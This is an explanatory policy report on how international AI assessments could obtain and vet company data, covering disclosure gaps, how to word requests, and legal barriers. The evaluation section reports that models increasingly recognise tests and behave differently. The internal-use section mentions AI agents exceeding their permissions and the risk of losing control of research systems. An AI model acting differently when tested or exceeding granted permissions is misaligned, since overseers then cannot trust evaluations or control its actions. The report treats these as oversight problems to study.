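# Company data in public scientific assessments of AI: obstacles to sharing and conflicts of interest

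## Public scientific reports on AI and the company data they lack

A public assessment of AI is a report, commissioned or backed by a government or an international body, that reviews the scientific evidence on AI to inform governments. Two of them are global: the *International AI Safety Report*, which began as a British initiative in 2023, and the reports of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which started work in 2026. For each, an assessment body (a panel or writing team, supported by a secretariat) gathers research findings on what AI systems can do, what harm they may cause and how people might prevent it.

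The companies that build AI systems hold much of the evidence on those questions, including the results of internal tests, records of how people use their products and files on incidents. Company data is information that only the company holds unless it shares it, and a supplying company is one that gives some of this data to an assessment body. Neither report has a formal route for receiving company data. An assessment body that wants it has to persuade a company to share it, and then decide how far to trust material from a company whose products it is assessing.

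### Who writes the two reports, and from what

The UK government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. The government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair this "state of the science" report on the risks of advanced AI. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has provided the secretariat, sharing that work for the second edition with Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded.

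The web page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a team of over 30 people wrote the second edition under the chair, with full discretion over the text. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which gave technical feedback only. Eighteen industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, then read a consolidated draft, as did civil society groups and senior academics. The writers took up comments where they thought it appropriate. This process lets companies comment on a draft, but it does not entitle the writers to see companies' unpublished records.

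The UN panel has a firmer legal footing. The General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It has 40 members, who serve for three years in their personal capacity. According to the United Nations, over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied, the General Assembly appointed the 40 in February 2026, and in March the members elected two co-chairs: Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, and Bengio, who therefore has a leading role in both assessments. The UN secretariat supports the panel but does not review or approve its findings. (The United States has still objected to the "nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the members, as the Inquirer reported.)

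The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) had to be finished within about three months of the panel's first meeting. The panel wrote it over one three-day plenary and some 60 online meetings. When the United Nations (2026) released the report on 1 July, it promised a first comprehensive report in 2027.

The two bodies follow nearly the same rule on sources. Bengio and colleagues call their report a synthesis of existing research and drew on evidence published before December 2025. The General Assembly gave the UN panel the task of "synthesizing and analysing existing research". It also allowed the panel to consult outside experts informally and required members to disclose conflicts of interest, but it made no provision for company data.

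### What a synthesis leaves out

A synthesis can draw only on published material, including what companies publish. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's own study of how people use ChatGPT. The UN panel cites a technical report on Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic published in April 2026, less than three months before the panel's own report appeared. Some prominent findings rely on company sources. For example, part of the evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in cyberattacks comes from security analyses by AI companies. But a synthesis cannot include what a company decides to keep to itself, so in practice companies control an important part of the evidence available to its writers.

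According to the United Nations panel, companies largely design the methods for testing the safety of their own models. Beyond the disclosures that the law requires, government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". An assessment body therefore cannot bypass the companies by asking governments for data, although older scientific bodies often could. The UN's committee on the effects of atomic radiation, for example, works partly from data that governments provide. In AI, the private sector produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, by the count that the panel cites, and most governments, including those of many rich countries, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves.

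The gap contributes to what both assessments call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act before the evidence is in, but harm may occur first if they wait. The dilemma is unusually severe for AI because capabilities change within months, while evidence about their effects takes much longer to collect and assess.

The panel reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. A study that began with the leading model of early 2025 and spent a year on fieldwork and review would describe a system far behind the current one when it was published. The developer has test results before it releases a model and usage records from the first day after release. Company data could therefore shorten the delay that creates the dilemma, at least for questions that such records can answer. They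 would help less with slow effects such as changes in employment, because most of the relevant information is outside the company.

### The case for a route to company data

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) gave the fullest early statement of the problem. It came out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, held with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in July 2024. It was published that August, after the interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* and before the UN panel existed. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues praised the interim report but listed its limits, including that its writers had relied solely on "high-quality" published sources and had no mechanism for bringing in classified or proprietary data.

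Pouget and colleagues started from how official scientific reports usually work. The best-known model, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), relies on peer-reviewed literature, and a full cycle takes five to seven years. This approach does not suit advanced AI, partly because researchers often publish important work outside peer review, which is slow. The interim report's writers had already accepted sources that no journal had reviewed. Much of the most recent data on what frontier systems can do, how people use them and what effects they have is also proprietary, so a report that wants to be current must draw on companies directly. Pouget and colleagues cautioned that companies' conflicts of interest, legal concerns and competition "could color the data they choose to share". Without peer review to rely on, the report's writers would also have to vet every source themselves.

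Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single institution could do all this and also win the trust of the world's governments. Scientists who work quickly and independently can form relationships with companies and assess the information they provide, but governments may not accept the result. Governments are more likely to accept the result of a process that involves all of them, but such a process is slow and open to political bargaining. They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would lead a broad one over several years, with member states deeply involved, roughly on the IPCC's model. Independent academics would write a narrower annual report on the risks of advanced AI, in the tradition of the Bletchley report.

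The paper presents an argument from an expert workshop and does not measure how much companies withhold or how far their choices distort the available evidence. Its 24 authors, who did not all endorse every point, included a writer of the interim report and a policy lead at the non-profit research lab of Cohere, an AI company. Still, the paper's central observation is hard to dispute, and the later reports support it.

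Pouget and colleagues, however, treat two obstacles as one. They wrote that an emphasis on peer-reviewed research "rules out the most current proprietary information", as if looser standards for sources would let that information in. An assessment body can decide on its own to cite preprints and company reports, and both bodies now do, but it cannot make a company release its records. Secrecy is the bigger obstacle, and a body that relaxes its source rules without dealing with secrecy will mostly end up citing more of what companies wanted to publish anyway.

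### Biased sources and false ones

Pouget and colleagues gave the "coloring" of shared data a single sentence and no worked case, so the terms behind it need some care.

A conflict of interest exists when someone who produces, supplies or judges evidence stands to gain from what it shows. Suppose a company runs an evaluation (a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves) to see whether its new model could help an amateur carry out a cyberattack. If the score is low, the company can launch the model without expensive safeguards. The company therefore has a conflict of interest before anyone runs the test, even if its staff go on to run it scrupulously and report the score accurately.

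Selective disclosure means sharing some results and withholding others depending on what they show. Suppose a company runs ten evaluations of whether its model refuses dangerous requests. The model passes seven and fails three, and the company sends only the seven passes to the assessment body. Every figure in the submission is correct, but readers see seven passes out of seven instead of seven out of ten because the company left out the total number of evaluations it ran.

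A false source reports something that did not happen, such as a pass where the model failed, whereas a biased source may report only true things and still mislead through what it picks, measures or leaves out. Bias does not require dishonesty either, because staff who hope for a low score can settle on an easy test in good faith.

Invented results and selective reporting call for different checks. Anyone who can repeat the seven evaluations will probably catch an invented pass. Repeating them won't expose selective reporting, because all seven results will match what the company reported. That requires knowing how many evaluations the company ran. Since selectively reported figures can be accurate, an assessment body has no good reason to treat every company figure as a lie and lose evidence that nobody else has. For the same reason, confirming that the figures are right provides less assurance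 than it seems to.

### Intermediaries, and what the UN chose instead

Pouget and colleagues sketched what the useful data might be:

- results of model evaluations
- anonymised data on what models can do
- deployment statistics
- observed impacts
- qualitative material, like that in the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, through which companies describe how they follow a voluntary code of conduct

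The list has only headings, with no ranking or detail on form, and companies do not disclose much of the information that would fall under them. In 2026, the UN panel noted that developers still had no agreed method for analysing usage patterns while protecting privacy.

Pouget and colleagues proposed trusted intermediaries, which are bodies that receive confidential company data and pass on checked, aggregated or anonymised findings. An intermediary could serve the whole scientific community, so that a company would not have to negotiate separately for each report, and it could make what companies share more consistent. They pointed to precedents in other fields, some of them public bodies and some non-profit coalitions of companies. They thought AI security institutes were well placed for the job, but noted that an office with regulatory powers, such as the EU's AI Office, may have a different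 relationship with the firms. Clear guidelines on how the intermediary would use the information would help to keep companies' trust. Reporting requirements could push companies to give accurate information, and so could safe harbours, which are rules that shield a company from certain legal consequences when it discloses information.

It is uncertain how willing companies would be to take part. The paper's evidence is one unnamed workshop participant's remark that industry had "meaningful interest" in doing so. An intermediary can strip out trade secrets and users' names, which removes some of the reasons for withholding data. But if the company in the example above sends only the seven passes, the intermediary can aggregate and share only those. Whether the arrangement helps against selective disclosure depends on what the intermediary has the right to see, which Pouget and colleagues left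 open.

An Oxford proposal from April 2025, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), recommended that experts with no direct ties to industry or government write the UN's report. An industry advisory council would meet them at least three times a year and comment on the working draft. Morse, Trager and Lall reasoned that people in industry have "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks" and might share more of it if the meetings were regular. Regular meetings may well make people more forthcoming, but the companies would still choose what to share.

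The General Assembly took up neither idea when it adopted its resolution four months later. It also departed from the IPCC model that Pouget and colleagues had favoured for the UN by setting up a panel of scientists whose reports do not need government approval. The panel is therefore free to write what it likes about company data, but it has no formal means of getting it. In its preliminary report, the panel called for sustained, structured dialogue between frontier developers, member states and scientists. It described the existing venues as "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and offered a UN-based platform as one option.

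## Deciding which company data to ask for

An assessment body that asks an AI company for "relevant safety data" leaves the company to decide what is relevant. The body does better to start from a question in its own report, work out what evidence would change the answer, and ask for that. Suppose the question is whether criminals use chatbots to write malware more often than they did a year ago. Test scores won't settle this, because they measure what a model can do rather than how people use it. The number of accounts the company banned for writing malware might settle it, if the figures cover both years and the company looked equally hard for such accounts in each.

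Some evidence can come from outside the companies. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), a comparison of companies' own evaluations with those of outsiders, found that academics and non-profits cover bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously than the companies do. But only developers can report authoritatively on matters such as where their training data came from or what a model cost. Since companies will answer a limited number of requests, an assessment body should ask them for facts that nobody else can establish.

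The developer is not always the right company to ask. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, distinguish the developer of a model from the host that runs it on its servers and the firm whose application people use. For instance, Mistral built Mistral Large, but Microsoft also hosts it. When people practise a language in Duolingo's app using an OpenAI model, Duolingo also receives the usage data, and it knows more than OpenAI about the setting. If anyone can download a model and run it privately, there may be no central usage records to ask for.

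### Information asymmetries

Bengio and colleagues list "information asymmetries" as one of the four main obstacles to managing the risks of AI. Developers often keep a model's training data and the safety problems that came up during its development to themselves, along with internal test results. Outsiders cannot get this information by building a similar model, because a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. If costs keep growing at their recent rate of about 3.5 times a year, the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027.

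The report accepts that protecting intellectual property, keeping a competitive advantage and making models more secure are legitimate reasons for companies to limit what they share about training data. It adds that secrecy can hide bad practice, such as training on copyrighted or unlicensed material. For development processes and risk assessments, it notes only that commercial considerations often make sharing difficult. An assessment body can take the same approach and judge whether each reason justifies withholding a particular record. Competition may justify withholding a list of datasets, but it is harder to see how it justifies withholding the number of safety tests that a model failed.

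### What companies already publish

The most detailed measure of disclosure is a yearly scorecard. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large models on which many other products run. They used 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 covered the resources that go into a model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects. Seven companies submitted their own reports addressing each indicator, and the team compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two team members scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by nearly 10 points on average.

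The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Companies earn points for disclosing information, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the information is true or that the model is safe.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made several others stricter. They also scored six companies that had not filed reports, whereas in 2024 they had required a report from every company. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

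The index also offers some evidence that precise questions get companies to disclose more. In 2024, when companies first had to answer the indicators themselves, they made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. But companies have since become less willing to take part, with 14 of the 19 contacted doing so that year and only seven of 23 in 2025. Those seven had four weeks to reply, and up to two more on request, so that they could collect answers from different teams and clear them for release. An assessment body with a deadline like the UN panel's three months would have to send its questions almost at once.

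It should still search public documents first, to avoid wasting requests on information that is already public. For the six companies without reports, Wan and colleagues had both people and an AI agent search. On average, the agent found material that the people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed material that they had found on eight. It also returned passages that only looked relevant, so experts had to check its results.

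Companies also publish reports under the G7's Hiroshima framework, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs. The OECD launched version 2.0 in May 2026, when more than 50 companies had pledged to report, according to IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026). The new questionnaire has seven themes, including risk identification, incident management and research investment. Several questions now pair tick boxes with free text, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how they carry it out. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, a November 2026 blog post, drew on the 31 reports submitted between June and September.

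The first figures from those reports concern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of these 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other systems that an agent can reach.

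Readers can learn little about the leading developers from these numbers. The OECD's list of reports includes Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea, and each counts as one organisation. The OECD does not verify what organisations submit and tells them to leave out confidential and proprietary information. An assessment body therefore cannot use the framework to obtain company data, but it can use the reports to prepare a request. For example, if a company reports that it assesses whole agent systems, the body can ask for the results.

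### Internal evaluation results

A company's own evaluations provide evidence about how a model could be misused and how well its safeguards hold. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A wide range of test results could fit that description, so an assessment body needs the scores, thresholds and test conditions to judge how close a model came to providing such help.

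Companies publish far more about what their models can do than about the models' risks and safeguards. Of the 13 companies in the index, 12 published evaluations of capabilities, but only four met the standard for publishing evaluations of risks when they released the model, and three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Two released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the capability tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI.

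No company in the index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the answers may score well without having the skill, so the amount of overlap affects how to interpret every score.

A request should cover all of the company's evaluations of a given risk, including those of unreleased versions of the model. For each evaluation, the company should state how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and whether safeguards were on. It should also report any sign that the model recognised the test, because Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and behave differently.

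Even complete test results can miss harm in everyday use, so an assessment body studying such harm needs records of that use. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as before on standard benchmarks.

### Usage records

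Usage records can show who uses AI for what, such as how many people ask a chatbot about a medical symptom or which tasks programmers hand over to it entirely. They matter most for risks that develop through ordinary conversation. According to Bengio and colleagues, limited access to real interactions holds back independent research on how chatbots and AI companions affect people's autonomy.

Companies cannot simply hand over the conversations, which are full of personal and business secrets. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system with which Anthropic studies conversations with its Claude models without anyone reading them:

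1. The system takes a sample of conversations, and a model notes features of each, such as its topic and language. The model's instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Software converts each topic description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and then groups neighbouring descriptions into clusters.
3. The system discards any cluster that comes from too few conversations or accounts.
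4. A model reads examples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.
6. The system sorts the clusters into broader categories, which analysts can browse on a map.

Anthropic tested Clio's sorting on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics it knew. Clio put them in the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. A separate audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final summaries. These are the company's own tests, and the first measures how well Clio identifies topics, which is easier than judging whether someone came to harm.

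Nor does the design give a mathematical guarantee of privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) takes up the problem of extracting private information from Clio's output.

For an assessment body, the most useful number in the paper may be the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations, which was about $49. A company with such a system can hardly refuse a new question because of cost. The body could supply a question, such as "Is the user asking for advice about their own medical symptoms?", and get back the percentage of conversations where the answer is yes, without any conversation leaving the company.

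The third step limits what Clio can find, however. If five people ask for help with a biological weapon, their conversations may form a cluster too small to meet the privacy threshold, and the report would then omit them. A usage study of this kind is good evidence about common behaviour, but if it does not mention a rare and dangerous use, that is not evidence that nobody attempted it. An assessment body needs misuse records to learn whether anyone did.

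Published usage studies also leave out whole groups of users. The Clio paper excluded Anthropic's business customers, including everyone who used the models through its API, the interface that lets other software call a model. Later reports in the company's Economic Index series widened the coverage. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) introduced five measures, none of which covers harm. They track the skills of the user and the AI, the complexity of the task, how much autonomy people gave Claude, whether Claude succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, education or personal.

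Anthropic's and OpenAI's studies each cover only part of the use of the company's models. For its June report, Anthropic (2026) sampled often enough to show hourly patterns and gave separate monthly results for conversations in its chat and Cowork products and for its own API. That API does not include use of Claude through other companies' cloud services. The report also included the first findings from a survey, launched in April, on how people thought AI was changing their work. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use, which also relied on automated classification, covered consumer accounts and left out business customers.

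Companies also publish few totals. Wan and colleagues found that no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. Without totals, a reader who learns that 2% of conversations concern some topic can't tell whether that means thousands of people or millions. Stein and colleagues suggest asking for the number of users and the total volume of use, then for breakdowns by sector and region. They warn that competitors could use the breakdowns to find markets that are still open. Broad ranges may be enough for the assessment and easier for a company to release.

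### Misuse and incident records

Misuse records cover what a company catches people doing with its models, such as running scams or writing malware. Incident records cover events in which a system caused harm or nearly did. Both can help show how often a risk already leads to harm and whether it is growing. For example, Bengio and colleagues found that harm from scams, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but that there is limited systematic data on how common and severe it is.

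Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a review of more than 150 documents on 13 providers, similarly found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI, but not how often harms and serious incidents occur. Providers report child sexual abuse material that users upload or generate, but how common other misuse is remains unknown. They voluntarily report some security incidents but often overlook broader harms to users and society. The review also found that companies increasingly share information in private, so an official elsewhere in government may already have the record that an assessment body wants.

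Case studies, in which a company describes one criminal group and how the company caught it, are useful for learning how misuse works but cannot show how common it is. To find that out, an assessment body should ask for monthly counts of each type of misuse, along with the number of users and a description of how the company looked for misuse. Without the last two, the body can't tell whether a rising count reflects more misuse, more users or better detection.

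A checklist already exists for data on individual incidents. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what companies that sign the EU's code of practice must tell authorities, including the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and the company's response. Using the same headings would let companies reuse what they have written for authorities.

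### Training data and compute

A model's training data affects what it can do. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering this data kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge, such as how biological threats work. Whether developers do this, and how thoroughly, matters a great deal for models that anyone can download and modify. The companies disclose little about their training data. In the index, eight of the 13 provided none of the basic facts that Wan and colleagues looked for, such as the data's size and mix of languages.

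The intellectual property and competition arguments for secrecy are strongest for training data, so the best requests about it are narrow. An assessment body can ask whether the company filtered out material on a named hazard, how it chose what to remove, what share of the data it removed and how the model then did on tests of that hazard. It can also ask how much of each test cited in the assessment appeared in the training data. These answers reveal much less about how to build a competing model than a list of every website the company copied, which an assessment body has little use for.

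Compute, the amount of calculation used to train and run a model, helps explain how fast capabilities are growing and how much energy they require. Some rules also use it to decide which models need closer oversight. Only IBM and Writer, neither of which develops the largest models, disclosed the compute for their final training run, so the figures are missing for the models that probably used the most. A request should also cover the compute a model uses when it answers, because developers can now improve results by letting a model work longer on each problem.

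### Internal use of AI

Companies use AI systems internally for some time before releasing them, and they never release some of them. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading companies have internal systems more capable than any public system. An assessment that covers only released models therefore misses the most capable ones. Internal use also bears on two of the most disputed questions about AI: whether AI is speeding up its own development, and whether companies can keep control of systems that do much of their research.

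Public information is scarcest on how much of a company's AI research is already done by AI. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all list the automation of AI research as a risk in their safety frameworks, which describe what each company intends to do if a model's capabilities cross some threshold. The frameworks do not show how much of this research is already automated. None of the 100 indicators in the Transparency Index covers this either, so a company could get a perfect score without disclosing it.

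An assessment body could start by asking when staff began to use each major model, when the company finished its safety evaluations, and when the public got access. These dates would show how far public evidence lags behind internal use and whether the company tested the model before relying on it. The body could then ask what share of research tasks the company gives to AI agents, how much of their work people check, and how often agents have exceeded their permissions. Companies may well resist questions about unreleased products, but they might agree to give the dates after a release, when the information is less useful to competitors.

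### How to word a request

Suppose a company reports that it banned 300 accounts last quarter for writing malware. That number means little without a denominator, which here is the number of users. If 3 million people have registered and 300,000 of them used the product that quarter, the rate is 1 in 10,000 registered users or 1 in 1,000 active users. A request for only "the share of users" lets the company choose which rate to report.

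Other details can matter as much. The bans and the users must come from the same period, because dividing a year's bans by one month's users doesn't give a meaningful rate. The number of banned accounts can also differ from the number of people behind them. Tamkin and colleagues, for example, describe how Anthropic used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts that produced spam. Finally, bans reflect only the misuse that a company detects. If it catches half of the offending accounts, 300 bans mean that there are 600 such accounts. If a better detector then catches three quarters of them, bans will rise to 450 with no change in misuse.

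A good request fixes the period, the definition, the denominator and the method, and it asks for all results rather than examples. For the malware question it might read:

> For each month from July 2025 to June 2026, please give the number of accounts you banned for using your models to write or improve malware, and quote the rule they broke. Count each account once, and state how many belonged to networks under common control. Please also give the number of accounts active each month and the number your detection system screened. Describe how the system works and list any changes to it, with dates. Include every product. If you cannot provide a figure, please state whether you do not have it or are withholding it, and why.

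The last sentence separates two kinds of blank that otherwise look alike. Wan and colleagues similarly gave a company credit if it explained that it lacked a piece of information and named the firm that had it.

With small changes, the same wording works for evaluations. The period becomes the dates when the company tested the model, the definition states what counted as a pass, and the denominator is the number of attempts. "All results" should include tests that the company stopped early or replaced, because it could easily leave those out in good faith.

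A breakdown does not need to list every item. After talking to companies, Wan and colleagues limited several of their questions to the five largest items, such as the top five data sources. This saves the company work and loses little information, as long as the company also gives the overall total.

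## Legal obstacles to sharing and how to clear them

A company that receives a precise request for data will probably pass it to its lawyers, who may reply that the law does not allow the company to share the data. Sometimes a law or contract does forbid disclosure. More often, disclosure is lawful but carries a risk that the company can choose to accept, such as an opponent using the data against it in a lawsuit.

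When a company cites the law as a reason not to share data, an assessment body should ask it to name the rule and the records it affects. Most of these rules apply only to some forms of a record, so the body can often change its request to ask for a form the rule doesn't cover. The rules described here are mainly those of the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, and any agreement needs a lawyer who knows the law of the countries involved.

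### Trade secrets and confidentiality promises

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the EU's trade secrets directive, both from 2016, a trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Training methods, the mix of training data and the rules for detecting misuse can all qualify. These laws penalise people who take or misuse somebody else's secret but leave owners free to share their own, so they almost never forbid a company to answer a question about its own work.

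Careless sharing can end trade secret protection. If a company emails its data-filtering method to 40 panel members who have not agreed to keep it secret, a court may later decide that the company did not take reasonable steps to protect it, and rivals could then copy the method. Having everyone sign a confidentiality agreement before the company shares any data removes most of this risk. The agreement should name the people who may see the data, the purpose for which they may use it and the date by which they must delete it. It should also list what the writers may publish, because otherwise they may read decisive evidence that they cannot cite.

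Confidentiality agreements prohibit AI companies from sharing some information that belongs to others. A company may have promised a bank not to disclose how the bank uses its model, or promised an outside tester to keep the test questions private. The company can ask for consent, which takes time, or share something the agreement doesn't cover. Test scores are often useful without the questions, and some customer contracts let the supplier publish combined statistics. If a contract prevents the company from sharing any data about a product, the company can still say what is missing, so that readers know the figures are incomplete.

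### Privacy law and conversation records

The main privacy law for conversation records is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It applies to companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU, and fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law covers any information about an identifiable person. Deleting the user's name from a conversation is not enough to exempt it, because other details can together reveal who the user is. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about a rare illness may also mention their village and employer.

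The GDPR does not forbid all sharing of personal data, but it sets several conditions:

- The company needs a legal ground, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own rights do not outweigh.
- It must normally keep to purposes compatible with the one for which it collected the data. The regulation treats scientific research and statistics as compatible if there are safeguards.
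- Information about health, religion, politics or sex life needs a further ground, and chatbot conversations are full of it.
- Transfers outside the EU need their own legal basis.

A company that wanted to send a million readable conversations to an international panel would have to meet all of these requirements, and its lawyers would have good reason to refuse.

The regulation does not cover anonymous information, meaning information from which nobody could identify a person by means they are reasonably likely to use. A worldwide monthly count of banned accounts is clearly anonymous, but a table showing that the company banned one account in Luxembourg in March for asking about a poison may not be. Companies should therefore merge or leave out small groups. Anthropic's Clio system, described earlier, discards small clusters for the same reason. The company still needs a legal ground for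 counting the accounts, because that involves personal data. To clear the result for release, it can write a short note explaining how it made the figures anonymous and stating the size of the smallest reported group.

In September 2025 the EU's highest court held that data in which a code replaces each name can be personal for the organisation that holds the key to the codes, but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. Conversation text rarely qualifies as non-personal for the recipient, because the text itself often identifies the writer.

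An AI company often handles business customers' conversations as a "processor", which may act only on the customer's instructions, so even a statistic drawn from them may need the customer's agreement. This may be partly why published usage studies tend to leave business customers out.

If an assessment depends on reading conversations, for example to study how AI companions talk to lonely people, researchers can ask users for their chats instead of asking the company. The GDPR entitles people to a copy of their own data, and they can donate their chat histories without the company's permission. Volunteers may differ from other users, though, so donated chats are better for studying how something happens than how often it happens.

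### Competition law when rivals pool information

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition. Some agreements, such as price-fixing, are illegal whatever the reason. US courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A safety motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for an agreement among engineers not to compete on price.

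Competition law is a serious obstacle only when companies pool their data or when the assessment body shows one company another's answers. Exchanging information in these ways can itself break the law, because rivals who know each other's plans can compete less hard without agreeing to. A company that answers the body on its own makes no agreement with a rival and learns nothing about one.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a law-firm analysis from October 2026, separates exchanges that resemble ordinary cybersecurity work from those closer to commercial strategy. The table applies that distinction to the data an assessment body might want.

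| Data that rivals might see | Antitrust risk | Suitable form for an assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, attack methods, defensive techniques | Lower | Technical details for security staff, general findings for the report |
| Past misuse and incidents | Lower | Combined figures, or figures that each company publishes itself |
| Capabilities of unreleased models, release dates, training investment | Higher | Separate answers to the body, for publication after release |
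| Prices, costs, customers, output, strategic plans | Highest | Broad ranges, and only if the assessment needs them |

A third party can lower the risk by collecting each company's figures separately and releasing only a combined result. In their 1996 statements on health care, US agencies said they would not normally challenge a survey of prices or costs if a third party ran it, the data were over three months old, at least five firms contributed to each figure, no firm accounted for more than 25% of it, and nobody could work out an individual firm's prices. The agencies withdrew the statements in 2023, so meeting these conditions no longer guarantees anything, but they are still a sensible starting point for designing a data-sharing arrangement. The conditions are hard to meet in AI, where a handful of companies dominate and one may have more users than the rest together.

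#### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, limits what its members share and what they may do with it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief from May, member firms signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have since piloted it. The information must fall into one of three categories:

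- vulnerabilities and other flaws, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards
- threats, such as people who try to gain unauthorised access to models
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

Recipients may use the shared information only for nine listed purposes, including designing evaluations, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. Prices, customers and user numbers are not in any category. The Forum reports that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no examples or figures.

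An assessment body can copy this design, but it will have trouble getting data through the agreement itself. The nine purposes do not mention public reports, so a member would probably need a rival's permission to pass on that rival's information. The Forum says it is exploring ways to share information with governments. Even if it starts doing so, the categories would leave out most evidence on everyday harms, such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

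#### Guidance and bills in 2026

Companies have had less official advice since late 2024, when the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on a replacement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, and others urged them to include safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity.

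In a 2014 statement that offers a model, the two agencies assured companies that antitrust law should not stand in the way of legitimate cybersecurity information sharing. In September 2026 Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that the government was considering an update for AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Experts were still asking for guidance in November. Most contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption but thought that agency advice would help. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

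In the meantime, companies can describe a planned arrangement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department expects to challenge the arrangement. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* objects that this often takes months. That is too slow for stopping an attack in progress but fast enough for a yearly report. An assessment body could draft one protocol for pooled data and ask the companies to submit it jointly for review.

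In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill that would go further. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would exempt exchanges about six kinds of security risk, including help with biological or cyber weapons and loss of control over AI. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. They could not exchange price or cost information, and recipients would need internal controls against other uses. The bill would also let companies agree to delay a model, after notifying the Justice Department.

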